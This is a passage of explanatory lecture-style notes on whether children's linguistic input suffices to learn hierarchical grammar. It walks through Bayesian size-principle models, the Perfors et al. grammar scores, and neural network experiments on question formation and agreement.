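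The comparison also assumes that every choice between two rules requires about the same amount of evidence. But the amount depends on the prior odds, as it did for the shopper's assistant. A child who already leaned towards the hierarchical rule, for whatever reason, would need fewer examples than one who leaned the other way.

### Why counting could not end the dispute

The two sides' figures differ less than they seem to once we put them on the same scale. If we apply Legate and Yang's rates to the 750,000 questions that Pullum and Scholz estimated, a child in one of the poorest households hears between about 340 and 510 disambiguating questions by the age of three. Pullum and Scholz had already asked whether 750 would be enough. So the two sides still disagree mainly about what a learner can do with a few hundred examples among millions of sentences.

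Whether that is enough depends on the learner. Suppose a learner, like the shopper's assistant, treats each disambiguating question as 19 times more probable under the hierarchical rule than under the linear one. Even if it began with odds of a million to one in favour of the linear rule, five such questions would lead it to favour the hierarchical rule, and Nina's recordings alone contain fourteen. Several hundred might make no difference to a learner that dismissed anything so rare as a slip of the tongue.

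Which sentences count as examples also depends on the learner. All eighteen questions that Legate and Yang found begin with a word such as "where" or "what". These questions help a child who uses one rule for all questions, but a child who treated yes/no questions as a separate construction would have found no direct evidence in either set of recordings.

Another of Pullum and Scholz's cases has the same feature. In "John has a blue glass but Alice doesn't have one", the word "one" can mean "blue glass" and not just "glass". The linguist C. L. Baker thought a child could learn this only by hearing such a sentence when Alice plainly did have a glass of some other colour, which must be unusual. Pullum and Scholz replied that common sense is often enough to settle the meaning. In the Wilde play, Lady Bracknell can't remember a general's Christian name but has no doubt that he had one. She knows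 his surname, so "one" must mean "Christian name" and not just "name". Such evidence is easy to find for a learner that can reason this way, but a learner that registers only strings of words would hardly ever get any.

Pullum and Scholz examined four cases in all and concluded that the argument "still awaits even a single good supporting example". Some researchers in moral psychology make a similar argument about moral rules. The *Appendix* to a set of lecture notes on that field counts one good example for the language argument since Pullum and Scholz's review, a 2003 study of 18-month-olds by Lidz, Waxman and Freedman. Other researchers disputed that study too.

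Indirect evidence is even harder to count. A sentence in which "he" stands for "the man who is tall" might help a child see that those five words form a single phrase, and so might thousands of other sentences that aren't questions. Counting them would require knowing which sentences a learner connects with which rules. Yang and colleagues removed the direct examples from their training text, but they accept that some of the sentences they left in as indirect evidence may have provided important cues. They trained three kinds of language model on the same remaining text, and the models differed in which grammatical rules they picked up.

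Legate and Yang also point out that the linear rule is only one of infinitely many wrong rules. Simple questions are equally compatible with moving the last auxiliary, or the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. But learning any subject requires some inductive bias, so this shows only that children have one. Both sides can accept that, and it leaves open whether the bias is specific to language.

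A claim that data are insufficient is therefore always a claim about some class of learners. This applies to values too, since whether a set of game levels can teach an agent to get the coin, and not just to reach the end, depends on the agent as well as the levels. Premise 2 of the argument covers the very large class of general learning methods, so proving it would require showing that the evidence is too thin for every one of them. A researcher can show that the evidence is enough for at least one method by building a learner that succeeds, although that wouldn't prove that children learn the same way.

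## Can a Bayesian learner with general priors find the right rule?

In *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus* (2005), Reali and Christiansen tested a learner that records only how often one word follows another. They trained it on 10,705 utterances that adults had addressed to children between 13 and 21 months old, none of which was a question like "Is the man who is tall happy?" The learner scores a new question by multiplying the probabilities of its neighbouring word pairs. They tested it on 100 pairs of questions, each with a grammatical version and one that followed the linear rule. The grammatical version scored higher in 96 of them.

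Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment, and the learner chose correctly 87 times out of 100. In 80 of those 87 cases, it succeeded because of the word pair "who is" or "that is", which occurs in "Is the lady who is there eating?" but not in "Is the lady who there is eating?" The learner had picked up these pairs from sentences without relative clauses, such as "Who is in there?" and "That is a rose", so its success depended on the fact that English happens to use the same words in both kinds of sentence. Many languages use separate words for the "who" of questions and the "who" of relative clauses. When Kam and colleagues relabelled the English words to match, the learner chose correctly only 18% of the time. It chose correctly 35% of the time on questions like "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" and 32.5% of the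 time on a set of Dutch questions.

A Bayesian learner can do something more ambitious, which is to compare whole grammars. It can also learn from what it doesn't hear.

### The size principle

Earlier, a thousand purchases that were both cheap and local left the shopper's assistant exactly where it started, because both hypotheses gave each purchase the same probability. They needn't do so. Suppose the shop stocks 40 cheap products and 10 local ones, and the shopper picks at random from whichever set they prefer. A product in both sets then has a probability of 1/40 under "prefers cheap" and 1/10 under "prefers local". If three purchases in a row come from both sets, the ratio of the likelihoods is

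$$\frac{(1/10)^3}{(1/40)^3} = 4^3 = 64$$

The assistant began with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "prefers cheap". It now favours "prefers local" by about 7 to 1, although every purchase has been consistent with "prefers cheap". Someone choosing freely among 40 cheap products could pick a local one three times in a row, but that would be a suspicious coincidence.

This is the size principle. If a hypothesis *h* allows |*h*| equally likely outcomes, and all *n* examples fit it, then

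$$p(d|h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

Each example multiplies the odds in favour of the narrower hypothesis by 4, so its advantage grows exponentially. A strong prior for the broad hypothesis only delays the result. If the prior odds were 1,000 to 1 in its favour, it would take five examples to reverse them, since 4⁵ is 1,024.

The principle depends on how the examples are chosen. If an assistant took three products off the shelf at random and the shopper said yes to each, both hypotheses would have predicted all three answers with certainty, so the odds would stay at 9 to 1.

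The size principle lets a child learning grammar use the absence of a form as evidence. Freidin worried that a child who hears only correct questions could go on believing that any auxiliary can move. But if this permissive rule leads the child to expect the two versions of a question equally often, each correct question favours the stricter rule by 2 to 1, and the fourteen in Nina's recordings together favour it by 16,384 to 1. Lidz, Waxman and Freedman had concluded from a study of 18-month-olds that the infants' knowledge of grammar must be innate. Regier and Gahl (2004) answered them with a simple Bayesian learner that acquired the same knowledge from the input because it was sensitive to the absence of certain patterns. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) showed more generally that, for a wide class of languages, a learner can recover the exact process that generates the sentences just by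 observing samples. Other researchers have applied the size principle to how children learn moral rules.

### Four kinds of grammar

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, asked whether ordinary speech to a child favours hierarchical grammars over linear ones in general, not only for the question rule. They used the adults' sentences in the recordings of Adam, one of the two children whose input Legate and Yang had counted. They replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "Eagles can fly" became noun, auxiliary, verb, and removed ungrammatical sentences and the most complicated types. This left 21,671 sentences with 2,336 distinct patterns, none of which was a question of the kind Chomsky considered decisive.

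A grammar here is a set of rules for building such patterns, and each rule has a probability. Perfors and colleagues compared four types:

- A flat grammar is a list of all the patterns in the data.
- A one-state grammar lets any part of speech follow any other.
- A regular grammar builds a sentence in one direction, a word at a time. Each rule supplies one word and specifies what sort of material can come next.
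- A context-free grammar has rules that combine whole phrases. For example, a noun phrase can consist of a smaller noun phrase and a prepositional phrase.

Only the context-free grammars are hierarchical. They can describe a phrase such as "the dog in the garden" once and reuse it as a subject, as an object or inside a larger phrase. A regular grammar often needs separate rules for each position, because what follows the phrase differs.

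The score of a grammar *G* of type *T*, given the data *D*, comes from Bayes' rule with one extra level:

$$p(G,T|D) \propto p(D|G)\,p(G|T)\,p(T)$$

Perfors and colleagues gave all four types the same *p(T)*, so this factor did not favour hierarchical grammars. The second factor, *p(G|T)*, is the probability of producing the grammar by randomly choosing how many categories it has, how many rules each category has, how long each rule is and which symbols it contains. It favours short grammars because every additional choice lowers the probability. In a grammar with 30 symbols, choosing the two symbols in one more rule alone makes the grammar 900 times less probable. If a regular and a context-free grammar are the same size, the regular one gets the higher prior because its rules can take fewer forms.

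The likelihood, *p(D|G)*, favours grammars that fit the data tightly. The probability of one way of building a sentence is the product of the probabilities of the rules it uses. If the grammar can build the sentence in several ways, their probabilities are added. The likelihood is the product of the resulting probabilities for all the patterns in the data. The probabilities of everything a grammar allows must add up to one, so a grammar that allows many sentences nobody says has less probability left for the ones people do say. This extends the size principle to grammars that allow infinitely many sentences.

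### The scores

Perfors and colleagues first designed the regular and context-free grammars by hand. These are their results for the full set of patterns. The scores are natural logarithms and are all negative, so the one closest to zero is the best.

| Grammar | Rules | Prior | Likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| One-state | 25 | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
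| Regular, narrow | 389 | −5,231 | −24,454 | −29,685 |
| Regular, medium | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
| Regular, broad | 117 | −1,390 | −27,123 | −28,513 |
| Context-free, small | 69 | −827 | −27,312 | −28,139 |
| Context-free, large | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

The large context-free grammar best balances size and fit. The flat grammar fits the data perfectly but is enormous, and the tiny one-state grammar fits badly. The large context-free grammar's log probability is 101 higher than that of the best regular grammar, which makes it e¹⁰¹, or more than 10⁴³, times as probable. But the small context-free grammar is less probable than the medium regular one, so hierarchical structure isn't enough by itself. The large grammar does better partly because it has extra rules for simple phrases, and so gives less probability to endlessly nested ones.

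Since a better regular grammar might exist, Perfors and colleagues also ran a computer search that started from the hand-made grammars and merged rules whenever this improved the score. The best context-free grammar's score rose to −27,000 and the best regular grammar's to −27,311, which widened the context-free grammar's lead. A separate search that built regular grammars from scratch reached only −28,414.

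With less data, the result changes. Perfors and colleagues made smaller sets by keeping only the patterns that occurred most often. The table gives the best hand-designed grammar of each type:

| Patterns in the data | Flat | One-state | Regular | Context-free | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −116 | −130 | −138 | −182 | Flat |
| 37 | −764 | −476 | −573 | −551 | One-state |
| 67 | −1,480 | −764 | −875 | −856 | One-state |
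| 268 | −7,337 | −3,338 | −2,892 | −2,730 | Context-free |
| 465 | −13,466 | −6,034 | −4,772 | −4,649 | Context-free |
| 2,336 | −85,730 | −40,365 | −27,779 | −27,678 | Context-free |

The eight most common patterns average 1.6 words, and the simplest way to describe them is to list them. As the set grows to include longer and rarer patterns, the flat and regular grammars need more new rules than the context-free ones. The one-state grammar needs very few, but it fits the larger sets too poorly to be the best choice. The small context-free grammar for 67 patterns could cover 53% of all 2,336 patterns, compared with 32% for the best of the regular grammars.

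These rows aren't stages of development, because children don't hear all the common patterns first. When Perfors and colleagues divided the recordings by Adam's age instead, a context-free grammar scored highest at every stage. Even on the first hour of conversation, when he was two years and three months old, it scored −2,187, compared with −2,433 for the next best grammar.

The winning grammars also handle Chomsky's questions correctly. Adam's recordings include "Eagles that are alive can fly", and the data contain simple questions like "Can eagles fly?" From such sentences, the context-free grammars get a rule for noun phrases with relative clauses and a rule that puts an auxiliary before a noun phrase. Together these allow "Can eagles that are alive fly?" and exclude "Are eagles that alive can fly?" The regular grammars exclude both questions, including the correct one, because they have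 no rule that lets "fly" come straight after "alive".

However, no grammar in the study moves words, so the learner never chooses between Chomsky's two rules. The linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky also objected that these grammars don't capture the whole English auxiliary system. Perfors and colleagues agree, but reply that they were testing whether a learner could discover phrase structure, which any correct version of the question rule would need.

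### Counting each sentence once

The result depends on how the sentences are counted. Perfors and colleagues counted each of the 2,336 patterns once, however often Adam heard it, and linear grammars lost by 101. When they counted all 21,671 sentences separately, the best regular grammar scored −135,704 and the best context-free grammar −145,729, so linear grammars won by about 10,000.

Repetition has this effect because it gives the likelihood more weight without adding new patterns. The prior stays the same, so the advantage of a short grammar matters less and the penalty for allowing sentences that nobody says matters more.

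Perfors and colleagues defend their choice by noting that people don't build every sentence afresh. Someone who says "How's it going?" for the hundredth time is probably repeating a stored phrase, which isn't new evidence about grammar. They built a two-part model in which a speaker sometimes uses the grammar and sometimes reuses an earlier sentence, and the learner has to estimate which happened. The context-free grammar again scored higher, at −133,659 compared with −133,958. These scores come from eight partial searches, because there are far too many ways of dividing up the sentences to check them all.

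The defence is plausible, and the two-part model describes speech better than either simple count. But the defence means the learner needs a bias about what counts as separate evidence, as well as a preference for short grammars. Perfors and colleagues think this bias could come from general facts about memory, but say it is hard to tell whether it is specific to language.

### Learning what kind of rule to expect

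A learner in this model infers things at two levels, learning both particular rules and the type of grammar the language has. Psychologists call the second kind of knowledge an overhypothesis, a learned expectation about what kind of rule will apply. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott (2010), in *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions*, mention the shape bias in learning object names as an example. A child who knows that balls are round and spoons are spoon-shaped can infer that object names generally go with shape. After learning the word "whisk" from one example, the child will expect it to apply to other things of that shape, whatever their colour.

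The shopper's assistant could have acquired its 9-to-1 odds in this way. Suppose it has no idea what share of shoppers prefer cheap products, and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It then gets to know eight shoppers, all of whom clearly prefer cheap products. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the ninth will too is

$$\frac{8+1}{8+2} = 90\%$$

The assistant has learned something about shoppers in general, and that becomes its prior for a shopper it has never met.

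In the grammar study, Perfors and colleagues found that a learner can identify the type of grammar before it has learned the particular rules. An hour of Adam's input was enough to favour a context-free grammar, but far too little to contain every rule of English. They give two reasons. There are only a few types of grammar to choose from, but infinitely many possible grammars. And nearly every sentence is some evidence about the type, whereas only the sentences that use a particular rule directly support it.

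A child could therefore learn early that English is hierarchical, and this would constrain how the child interpreted rarer sentences, much as innate knowledge would. But Perfors and colleagues didn't simulate this last step, in which the learner would use what it had inferred about the type of grammar to learn particular rules faster. Researchers have since found ways to transfer a Bayesian prior into the starting weights of a neural network.

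### Who put the hierarchy there?

The main objection to the study is that Perfors and colleagues chose which grammars to compare, and included hierarchical ones. Their result shows that a learner can use speech to a child to pick a hierarchical grammar from a set that already contains some, but not that it would invent one if the set had none.

Perfors and colleagues accept this, and assume that a learner can only learn structures it can represent. But they reply that the ability to represent hierarchies isn't specific to language, since people also need it to understand family trees, organisations and plans. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument was supposed to establish a further constraint that rules out the linear alternatives. In 1980 Chomsky suggested that the mind's notation for grammatical rules cannot express "leftmost". The learner in the study could represent linear grammars, and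 gave them higher priors than hierarchical ones of the same size, but the data still led it to a hierarchical one.

In principle, a modeller could build in much less. A handful of basic operations is enough to express any computation, so a learner that started with those could assemble all four types of grammar. But some of the modeller's assumptions would remain, less visibly, in the choice of operations. That choice would determine which grammars had short descriptions, and therefore which ones the learner favoured.

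The reply is a good answer to the claim that no reasonable learner could succeed without innate knowledge of grammar. It is weaker as an account of how children learn, because the study leaves out how a learner would find the grammar. Perfors and colleagues wrote the context-free grammars themselves, using what linguists know about English, and no available program could reliably have found the best one from the data. They acknowledge that a child might need built-in biases to search effectively. They also supplied the parts of speech, and the best linear grammar might use quite different categories.

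### Do language models notice suspicious coincidences?

Large language models also generalise from a few examples, and *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do so by the size principle. It used the number game, in which a computer program follows an unknown rule to produce some whole numbers up to 100, and the player has to say whether it would also produce others. If it has produced 93, 43, 83 and 53, its rule might be "odd numbers" or "numbers ending in 3". There are 50 odd numbers up to 100 and 10 numbers ending in 3, so after four examples the size principle favours "ending in 3" by 5⁴, or 625, to 1.

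Padmanabhan and colleagues compared answers from 606 people, collected for an earlier study, with those of five language models and a Bayesian learner that had a list of 33 possible rules. They also made a second game with 500 cities, in which Frankfurt and Marseille, for example, might stand for Europe or for the whole northern hemisphere. The language models got their examples in a prompt, so the test measured how they reason after training, not how training changes them.

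As the number of examples rose from one to four, people's answers increasingly matched the narrowest rule that fitted the examples. The Bayesian learner almost always chose that rule. When the language models got only the examples and the question, most did no better than random answers. Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of the questions about numbers, while people answered yes to 24%. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples.

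GPT-4o scored 0.98 out of 1 when Padmanabhan and colleagues asked it directly whether particular numbers were even, prime and so on. An inability to recognize these properties therefore doesn't explain why its answers differed from people's. When they listed each number's relevant properties in the prompt, GPT-4o's answers became nearly identical to people's. Giving it two worked examples that included reasoning about the rule before the answer had a similar effect. The smaller models improved less consistently.

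All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models usually reason at length before they answer, so the condition with worked examples is probably a better guide to how they behave. Even in 2024, GPT-4o could favour the narrow rule once something led it to consider which rules were possible. The Bayesian learner didn't have to work this out, because Padmanabhan and colleagues had given it a list of the possible rules.

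## Which rule do neural networks learn from ambiguous sentences?

The rule a neural network learns from ambiguous sentences depends on its inductive bias. The network has no list of possible grammars like the one Perfors and colleagues gave their Bayesian learner.

The standard way to observe this bias is to train a network on sentences that fit both rules, then test it on sentences where the rules give different results. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) did this in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, using an artificial fragment of English with a vocabulary of only 66 words. Their networks read a statement followed by a marker indicating whether to repeat the statement or turn it into a question.

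| Statement | Repeat it | Turn it into a question |
|---|---|---|
| The newt can confuse my yak | In training | In training |
| The newt who will sleep can confuse my yak | In training | Only in the test |

In every training question, the first auxiliary was also the main one, so the linear and hierarchical rules both fit. The repetition task included sentences with a relative clause in the subject, but never showed how to turn them into questions. In the test, a network that follows the hierarchical rule begins its question with "can", and one that follows the linear rule begins with "will". McCoy and colleagues scored only this first word, because the networks often garbled the rest of the sentence.

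### Small changes to the architecture

The 2018 experiment used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. McCoy and colleagues tried three designs for this update, called the simple recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM. They built each with and without attention, a mechanism that lets the network look back at its earlier states while it produces its output. They trained each of the six architectures 100 times on each of two versions of the language, with different random starting weights each time.

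Only the GRU with attention chose the main auxiliary much more often than the first. The GRU without attention chose the first auxiliary nearly every time, as did most of the LSTMs, although one LSTM with attention had near-perfect accuracy. The architecture therefore made one rule more likely, but different starting weights could still reverse the result.

In the second version of the language, auxiliaries agree with their subjects, as in "the walruses that the newt does confuse do giggle". The auxiliary "do" agrees with "walruses", although "newt" is closer. All six architectures chose the main auxiliary more often after training on this version. Agreement is indirect evidence that English rules depend on structure, though it doesn't show how to form a question.

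Even the GRU with attention hadn't learned the rule children learn. It moved the main auxiliary to the front and left the other one in place in only 3% of its test questions. In 21%, it put the main auxiliary at the front but also left it in its original position, a common mistake among children. In another 24%, it put the main auxiliary at the front but deleted the other one, as in "Could his newt who giggle could swim?", a mistake Crain and Nakayama never heard a child make. A score based on the first word therefore overstates how closely these networks resemble children.

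A network might also get the first word right for reasons unrelated to hierarchy. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) checked this in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* by adding a second task, changing past-tense sentences to the present. The verb in "My zebra by the yaks swam" becomes "swims" if it agrees with its subject, and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. Again, the training sentences fitted both rules. A network with a general bias towards hierarchy should choose the hierarchical rule in both tasks.

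They also built a network whose computation followed each sentence's parse tree. It combined words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, in the order that a correct grammatical analysis would give. The table shows how often various networks followed the hierarchical rule, taking the median of 100 runs:

| Network | Questions | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 2% | 4% |
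| GRU without attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with attention based on position | 78% | 0% |
| GRU with attention based on content | 17% | 0% |
| GRU without attention, with brackets around each phrase in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-structured network with incorrect trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-structured network with correct trees | 99% | 94% |

The GRU's preference for the main auxiliary disappeared in the second task, so it wasn't a general bias towards hierarchy. Part of the explanation was a limit on the numbers in the network's internal state, which has no obvious connection with grammar. A GRU keeps these numbers between −1 and 1, but an LSTM lets some of them grow without limit. When McCoy and colleagues added the limit to an LSTM with position-based attention, its score on questions rose from 5% to 43%. When they removed the limit from the corresponding GRU, its score fell from 78% to 54%.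 They suggest that unlimited numbers make it easier to count words, and therefore to learn a rule about word order.

The tree-structured network was the only one that followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks. Training data could still override this bias, as the network learned the linear rule with 100% first-word accuracy when its training questions clearly supported that rule. But McCoy and colleagues gave the network the correct tree for every sentence, which is a large part of what a child has to work out.

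A year later, *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) tested the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which relies on attention and doesn't process words strictly one after another. Transformers did best of all on sentences like those in training, but showed a strong bias toward the linear rule when the two rules disagreed. The paper attributes the grammatical skill of large language models mainly to their huge training sets.

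### Networks trained on speech to children

An artificial language with 66 words leaves out most of the indirect evidence in real speech. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, therefore trained LSTMs and Transformers on the adults' speech in the American and Canadian conversations in CHILDES. The training text had 8.5 million words, slightly fewer than the lowest estimate of what an American child hears by age three.

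The networks learned to predict the next word well. Yedetore and colleagues then gave them six versions of each test question and recorded which one received the highest probability. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the versions put either "has" or "did" at the front and removed "has", "did" or neither from its original place. Two of the six versions follow from sentence structure alone. One of these two ranked highest in 26% of cases for the LSTMs and 27% for the Transformers, while random choice would give 33%. The type that ranked highest most often was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which is wrong as a whole but plausible from one word to the next.

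In a second experiment, the networks were trained to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from real conversations. They chose the first word of ordinary questions almost perfectly, but when the linear and hierarchical rules disagreed, they followed the linear one more often. With some pairs of auxiliaries they followed neither rule, and usually put the same auxiliary first wherever it appeared in the statement. A test that checks for only two rules can miss a third that depends on particular words.

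Yedetore and colleagues describe four views of which learners would generalise as people do from this speech: any learner, any learner that captures the speech's statistical patterns, some general-purpose learners, or only learners with a hierarchical bias. The first view was already untenable because some learners are too simple to represent the right rule, and their results rule out the second. They favour the last because LSTMs and Transformers are the best general-purpose learners of language available and should have found any clear evidence for the right rule. That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that they trained these networks in a way that showed what the architectures can do.

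### What can change the outcome

Researchers may have stopped training too early. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) reports that ordinary Transformers' use of the hierarchical rule could keep improving with further training, long after they had stopped improving on familiar kinds of sentence. "Grokking" means a late jump of this kind in how well a network generalises. Grokking doesn't fit the Bayesian picture neatly, since an ideal learner gets no new evidence from going over the same ambiguous sentences again.

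The training objective matters too. In the 2018 and 2020 experiments, the networks got feedback only on the sentence they produced, whereas a language model has to predict every word, including those in the original statement. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compared five objectives in Transformers trained from scratch and found that language modelling led to a preference for the hierarchical rule. The paper explains this preference using the Bayesian framework of Perfors and colleagues. But Yedetore and colleagues' networks were also language models, so this objective isn't enough by itself to produce it.

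*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that language models were more likely to learn the hierarchical rule when they were trained on sentences with embedded clauses, even though those clauses weren't questions. In "The walruses that the newt confuses giggle", the embedded clause separates "walruses" from its verb, "giggle". To predict both verbs, a network must keep track of two subjects at once, and representing the sentence as a tree is an efficient way to do that. In simpler sentences, each verb comes soon after its subject, so a record of neighbouring words is enough.

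Training on meaning may also help. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Yedetore and Kim in which Transformers were more likely to generalise hierarchically when their training included the meanings of sentences. Yang and colleagues also point out that most of these positive results come from artificial sentences, so it is hard to say how far they apply to children.

### Four kinds of sentence, at a child's scale

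Yang and colleagues' benchmark, PoSH-Bench, tests several kinds of grammatical knowledge in models trained on more realistic text. It covers question formation and three other phenomena that linguists have used to argue for innate grammar:

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
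| Islands, phrases that a question word can't move out of | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding, which limits what "herself" can refer to | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

Each of the nine subtypes has 500 such pairs. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every subtype when given the same questions in a prompt.

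Yang and colleagues trained their own models on 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly what children hear between the ages of three and five, and also on 100 million. For the three smaller sizes, they made one version with the direct evidence removed and one with it kept. These are the Transformers' scores, averaged over three runs:

| Direct evidence | Words of text | Questions | Islands | Binding | "Wanna" |
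|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 10 million | 55.7% | 68.2% | 52.8% | 77.7% |
| Removed | 30 million | 54.7% | 72.0% | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| Removed | 50 million | 53.8% | 72.2% | 65.1% | 84.9% |
| Kept | 10 million | 55.0% | 67.9% | 53.4% | 64.9% |
| Kept | 30 million | 53.3% | 78.9% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Kept | 50 million | 54.1% | 76.2% | 62.1% | 75.2% |
| Kept | 100 million | 51.9% | 81.5% | 73.1% | 92.1% |

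Models become more accurate on islands and binding with more training text, but their accuracy on question formation stays close to chance. More text does eventually help with question formation, since GPT-2, a Transformer trained on 40 gigabytes, scored 78.7% on it.

Keeping the direct evidence changed the score on questions by less than 1.5 percentage points, so these networks hardly used the evidence at issue in the dispute over how often children hear these questions. Even in the smallest corpus, about 0.2% of the 1.4 million sentences distinguish the two rules. That is nearly 3,000 examples, several times as many as a child would hear by age three at the rates Legate and Yang found.

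After training on 10 million words with no direct evidence, the Transformers scored above chance on all four phenomena. Yang and colleagues conclude that indirect evidence can be enough for some structural learning, but this conclusion looks weak for questions. They also trained 5-gram models, which predict each word from only the previous four, on the same text. These models scored 60.7% on questions, five points more than the Transformers, and 77.4% on "wanna", almost the same as the Transformers. A small advantage over chance may therefore come from familiar word sequences, as it did for the word-pair learner that Kam and colleagues re-examined.

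Binding is better evidence for the conclusion. The 5-gram models trained on the child-scale text scored below 50% on binding at every size, while the Transformers improved steadily. LSTMs trained on 100 million words reached 75.9% on binding and 82.8% on islands, but only 45.1% on questions. Island scores also varied widely by type. At 100 million words, Transformers scored 94.3% on sentences like "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" and 65.4% on islands formed by complex noun phrases.

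Children seem to learn the binding rule faster than the networks. In one earlier study, children followed it 57.5% of the time at around age four and 89.4% of the time at age six. The networks reached about 75% after 100 million words, which is more than a child hears by age five. The comparison is rough because the children were interpreting sentences, while the networks were ranking pairs.

Yang and colleagues then tried to close the gap by adding biases to a small Transformer and training it on 10 million words:

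- Before it saw any English, the model practised on an artificial language of nested brackets, which might prepare it for nested phrases.
- A "tree-planted" model learned to direct its attention according to the grammatical links between words, which a parsing program had marked in the training text.
- A third model began with a strong preference for recent words, which faded during training. This imitated the growth of a child's working memory.

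The tree-planted model did best on three broad tests of grammar, followed by the models with the fading preference for recent words. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Tree planting helped with questions and binding but not with islands, where combining bracket practice with the memory limit worked better. A bias that improves a model's grammar overall may therefore do little for a particular rule. Yang and colleagues caution that other versions of these biases, or other training settings, might have worked better.

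### A network with a stack

McCoy and colleagues' tree-structured network needed someone to supply the trees. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave networks a stack, which they could use to build something like a tree themselves. A stack is a memory in which the last item added is the first to come off. A network reading "The salamanders who do sleep don't amuse my newt" could put "the salamanders" on the stack when it reaches "who", process the relative clause, and take "the salamanders" off again in time for "don't".

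The network has to learn when to add items to the stack and when to remove them. Training works by small adjustments, so the stack has to allow partial actions, such as 70% adding an item and 30% removing one. In DuSell and Cotterell's more powerful version, the network tracks many possible sequences of actions at once, so it doesn't have to settle on one analysis of a sentence before reaching the end.

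They trained small networks of about 200,000 weights on ambiguous sentences in English and German. On English questions, an ordinary Transformer usually produced the first word that the hierarchical rule predicts, but tended to complete the sentence by the linear rule. A Transformer with the more powerful stack wrote the entire question correctly 32% of the time, compared with typically 0% in earlier work. McCoy and colleagues' tree-structured network had scored 69%, but it was given the correct trees.

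The stack didn't guarantee the hierarchical rule. When DuSell and Cotterell's networks changed past-tense sentences into the present, the one with the more powerful stack did better than the others but still tended to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. On German questions and on passive sentences, even the ordinary Transformer tended to follow the hierarchical rule. On English questions, though, changing the architecture while keeping the same ambiguous data clearly changed which rule the network learned. A stack isn't specific to language, since programs use stacks to track any nested structure, including brackets in arithmetic.

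### Does evidence about one construction help with another?

Perfors and colleagues' learner treated ordinary sentences as evidence that English is hierarchical. If neural networks did the same, they could apply that structure to questions they had rarely or never seen.

So far, neural networks seem to be poor at using what they learn from one task to choose a rule in another. In their 2020 experiments, McCoy and colleagues trained a GRU on questions and verb agreement together, and made only one of the two tasks ambiguous. Clear evidence for hierarchy in the other task raised the hierarchical score on the ambiguous one from 1% to 9% for questions, and from 4% to 17% for agreement. Yedetore and colleagues trained their networks to predict all the speech in their corpus before training them on questions. This moved LSTMs slightly towards the hierarchical rule and Transformers slightly away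 from it.

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested whether the evidence could carry over from one language to another. They first trained Transformers on Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian or Japanese. In one condition, half of this text was sentences supporting hierarchical agreement, and in the other, it contained none that their filter could identify. They then trained these models on English text without such sentences and tested them on pairs like "Dogs on the donkey play the cello" and "Dogs on the donkey plays the cello".

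| First language | Score without the evidence | Score with the evidence | Gain | Gain with no shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.04% | 61.49% | 5.45 points | 0.79 points |
| German | 52.83% | 54.52% | 1.68 points | 0.77 points |
| Russian | 51.07% | 52.11% | 1.04 points | 0.14 points |
| Japanese | 51.24% | 51.77% | 0.53 points | −0.26 points |

For the last column, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave every word or part of a word in the second text a new code number. A model that went from English to English then had the same grammar but an entirely new vocabulary, and it lost nearly all of its gain. When 1,000 of the codes stayed the same, the gain recovered to 5.76 points. A model that had learned that sentences are hierarchical should be able to use that knowledge with unfamiliar words, so these models' knowledge seems to have been closely tied to the words they learned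 it from.

Ordinary training might give a different result, because Yamaguchi and colleagues kept most of the network fixed during the second stage, so it could learn new words but not revise its inner layers. On a smaller test made from natural sentences, only the gain from English to English was reliable. They also say that they borrowed the study's design from the debate about children and make no claim about that debate.

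### What does this mean for innate grammar?

Researchers debated whether such experiments can teach us anything about people in a 2026 exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, centred on the work of the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald. Futrell and Mahowald hold that language models can help answer questions about how people learn language, but don't replace linguistic theory. Some critics think we can't learn much about human grammar from a system that learns from the statistics of word strings. Futrell and Mahowald reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that this treats modern networks like the simple word-sequence models of the past. They also warn against assuming that current models show the limit of what this research can achieve.

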